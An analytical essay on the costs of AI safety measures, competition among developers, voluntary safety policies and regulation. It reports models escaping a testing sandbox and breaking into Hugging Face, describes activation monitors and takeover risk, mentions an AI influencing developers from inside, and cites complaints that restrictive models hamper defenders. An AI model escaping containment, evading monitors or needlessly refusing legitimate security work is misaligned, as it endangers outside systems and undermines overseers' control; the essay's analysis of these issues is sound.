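A limit that barely reduces the usefulness of today's AI systems may reduce the usefulness of later systems more. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt considered how much developers would have to invest in safety, at each level of capability, to avoid a catastrophe. That investment is different from the usefulness lost by applying one particular method. A discount factor might reduce usefulness very little and still fall far short of the safety that a powerful system needs.

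Cotton-Barratt suggested that the necessary tax is low for early AGI. A system about as intelligent as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It might try to influence its developers from inside, but they could look for signs of this and would have far more physical power. The tax is probably low again for mature superintelligence, because by then researchers should know how to build minds that think safely without much supervision.

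On this view, the peak comes in between, with mildly or moderately superintelligent AI. Such systems could do enormous damage before anyone had a good theory of how to align them. AI might also speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt was not very confident about any of this, and offered it partly to give others something specific to disagree with.

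METR's latest results give some support to the worry about measurement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, and Cotton-Barratt thought that good alignment work might need a kind of philosophical competence that capabilities research does not. If models remain weaker at such work while AI takes over more of capabilities research, the necessary safety tax will rise.

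## Will developers pay a tax that remains?

Millidge thought that the leading developers could use safety methods even if they do make AI slower, more expensive or less useful, because those developers would face little competition. Millidge also thought that governments could require every developer to use such methods.

### How much slack does a developer have?

Leike's argument against slack, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, starts from customers' ability to switch. If several companies have equally capable base models and one company's alignment training makes its model worse at a particular task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to a competitor. Businesses that connect their own software to a model over the internet can switch especially easily. This is why Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

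Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which might explain its popularity just as well.

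Some security specialists now make a similar complaint about language models. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack, while the attackers face no such limits. He wants those teams to depend less on restrictive models. Leike predicted this reaction, though Bianco's advice doesn't show how many customers have left.

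Millidge forecast a "cosy and slow oligopoly", and the market is an oligopoly but not a slow one. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, have the strongest public models. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in early September (Fortune, 2026) and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If a developer delays a model for three months, its rivals may release a better one in that time.

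The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. A customer who dislikes a leading model's restrictions can use one of these instead, and an agreement among the American companies would not prevent that.

One commenter on Millidge's post doubted his reading of history because the nuclear arms race took over half a century and enormous geopolitical changes to calm down. That race was between states rather than companies in a market, but AI development has also become partly a race between states. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI improves, computing power can increasingly substitute for researchers, so Parrack thinks the country might lose little or no speed overall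 by slowing down. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for example if export controls broke down or if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't.

Even if Parrack is right, this slack belongs to the country. It doesn't help OpenAI to hold off Anthropic.

### What have developers paid voluntarily?

Developers have nevertheless accepted real costs that no law required. Anthropic (2026) describes the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025. They include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had promised such safeguards in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, and found it could introduce them alone and "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

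OpenAI accepted a larger alignment tax in 2026. In July, some of its models escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during testing and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one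 of its own models because of hacking risks.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each token (a word or piece of a word), and pass suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. That is twice the tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive, but in August the new requirements covered training, evaluation and the unreleased Astra, so they did not directly make each answer 20% more expensive for customers. OpenAI could spread the cost over all the revenue from the finished models.

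OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, because a model that breaks out of its tests threatens the company's own systems and reputation. Companies have less selfish reason to take precautions against subtler or more distant dangers. The pause also did not start a general halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause, and both companies continued to develop their models.

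Developers may accept an alignment tax and still fail to make their AI safe. A commenter under Millidge's post pointed out that many alignment taxes are extra steps that a developer has to get right, which is difficult even without competitors. If a project needs ten extra steps and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

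In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI had a monitoring system but wasn't using it on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). More slack might have given OpenAI time to find the gap in its monitoring, but someone would still have had to look for it.

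### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic once made a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

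Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason other than profit for a developer not to pause alone. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

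The policy now makes delay depend on what competitors do. Its commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
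| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the case that worries the people Millidge was answering. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its firm commitments to delay cover the two situations Millidge hoped for, in which a developer has plenty of slack or every developer accepts the tax. These commitments may soon matter in practice. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected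 from future models.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

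### Can governments make everyone pay?

A rule that bound every developer would remove the main reason for these exceptions. Commenters on Millidge's post doubted that governments could write a good one. One asked how a regulator would detect that someone was developing AI that needed to be safe, and what safety work the regulator would then require. Another thought that many legislators were too incompetent or corrupt, and that regulation might benefit the worst actors. A third suggested that a law would be most likely to pass if it benefited incumbents, because they would then support it.

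Anthropic's experience supports the doubt about standards. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but passing these tests is not enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 has a similar difficulty. He wants developers to agree on common limits that none of them will cross until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. The limits would depend partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

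−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave token *i* before seeing it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, so that the sum is −3 for both. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, they score 1.5 and 1.0, and the model with the lower score looks more advanced than it is. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but somebody would still have to decide which score is dangerous.

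Existing laws leave much of this to developers. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act as passed in 2024 allows the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices fit both laws.

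The European duty to reduce risks is stronger than anything in SB 53, but neither law sets a numerical risk limit for all models. In California, a developer largely chooses its own safeguards and then must follow them. Because the law can punish developers for breaking their promises, it gives them a reason to promise less.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

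METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how far a company could fall behind if it alone observed that wait. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a rival that didn't wait could increase that length by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 in that time. The waiting company would fall behind by less than this because it would also make some progress. If every competitor waited, none would fall behind the others as a result.

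OpenAI now makes a similar argument. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Both companies therefore accept much of the competitive argument that Millidge attacked, but they conclude that the tax should apply to every developer.

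The US administration has mostly resisted regulation. In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is close to the commenter's suspicion about incumbents. But The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October that the administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence".

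### Will developers adopt the cheapest safety methods?

Research on reducing alignment taxes usually assumes that developers are more likely to adopt a method with a lower tax. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines when this is true in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It is true of a developer that shares the researchers' concerns but has to hurry because of a competitor. It is also true of a less concerned developer that agrees to give up a set amount of usefulness to satisfy, say, employees who threaten to quit, as long as those employees choose the measures. Both developers will adopt the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

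The amount of usefulness lost to a safety measure is a worse guide to whether developers will adopt it when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or employees with different priorities. Suppose one measure removes ten units of risk and loses one unit of usefulness, while another removes two units of risk and loses three of usefulness. A developer that trades safety against usefulness efficiently will start with the first. But if an inspector can easily check the second and can't see the first, a developer that wants to satisfy the inspector may choose the second. Shlegeris thinks lost usefulness still matters in such cases, but may matter less than how easily outsiders can understand and verify a measure, and who likes it.

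A law could avoid this by capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover and letting developers choose how to stay under the cap. Shlegeris finds that implausible. He expects companies to run a takeover risk of about 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that agreed with him would do something much more drastic than argue over the exact cap. This is a serious difficulty for Millidge's fourth point, because governments can make developers accept an alignment tax, but the developers may spend the effort on measures that do little for safety.

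### Does useful safety work speed up dangerous AI?

If a safety method has a negative tax, nobody needs to force developers to adopt it. But a method that makes AI more useful also makes it more profitable, which attracts investment and may bring more powerful systems sooner. One critic argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it does this and also hides problems, by teaching models to avoid only those actions that people can recognise as bad.

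The effect on speed is more direct now that AI does AI research. Fortune reports that OpenAI's AI agents now produce over three days' worth of research for each day of work by its human researchers. Training that makes agents more reliable makes them better at this work, and so helps build the next model.

People who hope for negative taxes reply that the world is racing towards more powerful AI anyway. If safety researchers avoided every method that improved capabilities, companies would find other ways to improve them, with no benefit to safety. They argue that researchers should therefore look for methods that improve safety and capability together, so that even a company that cares only about capability has to adopt them. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the acceleration would happen anyway, and OpenAI's pause is some evidence that the pace isn't fixed.

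Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave safe advanced AI harder to build than dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years of work away and safe AI is twelve. A method that makes all AI research 25% faster reduces these to 8 and 9.6 years. The method has a negative tax in the everyday sense, but the dangerous system still comes first, and people have two years less to prepare for it. A method that took three years off the safe route and only one off the dangerous route would bring both down to nine. The defenders of negative taxes accepted the distinction and replied that they were celebrating only methods that would draw developers away from the dangerous route, not every capability gain from alignment research.
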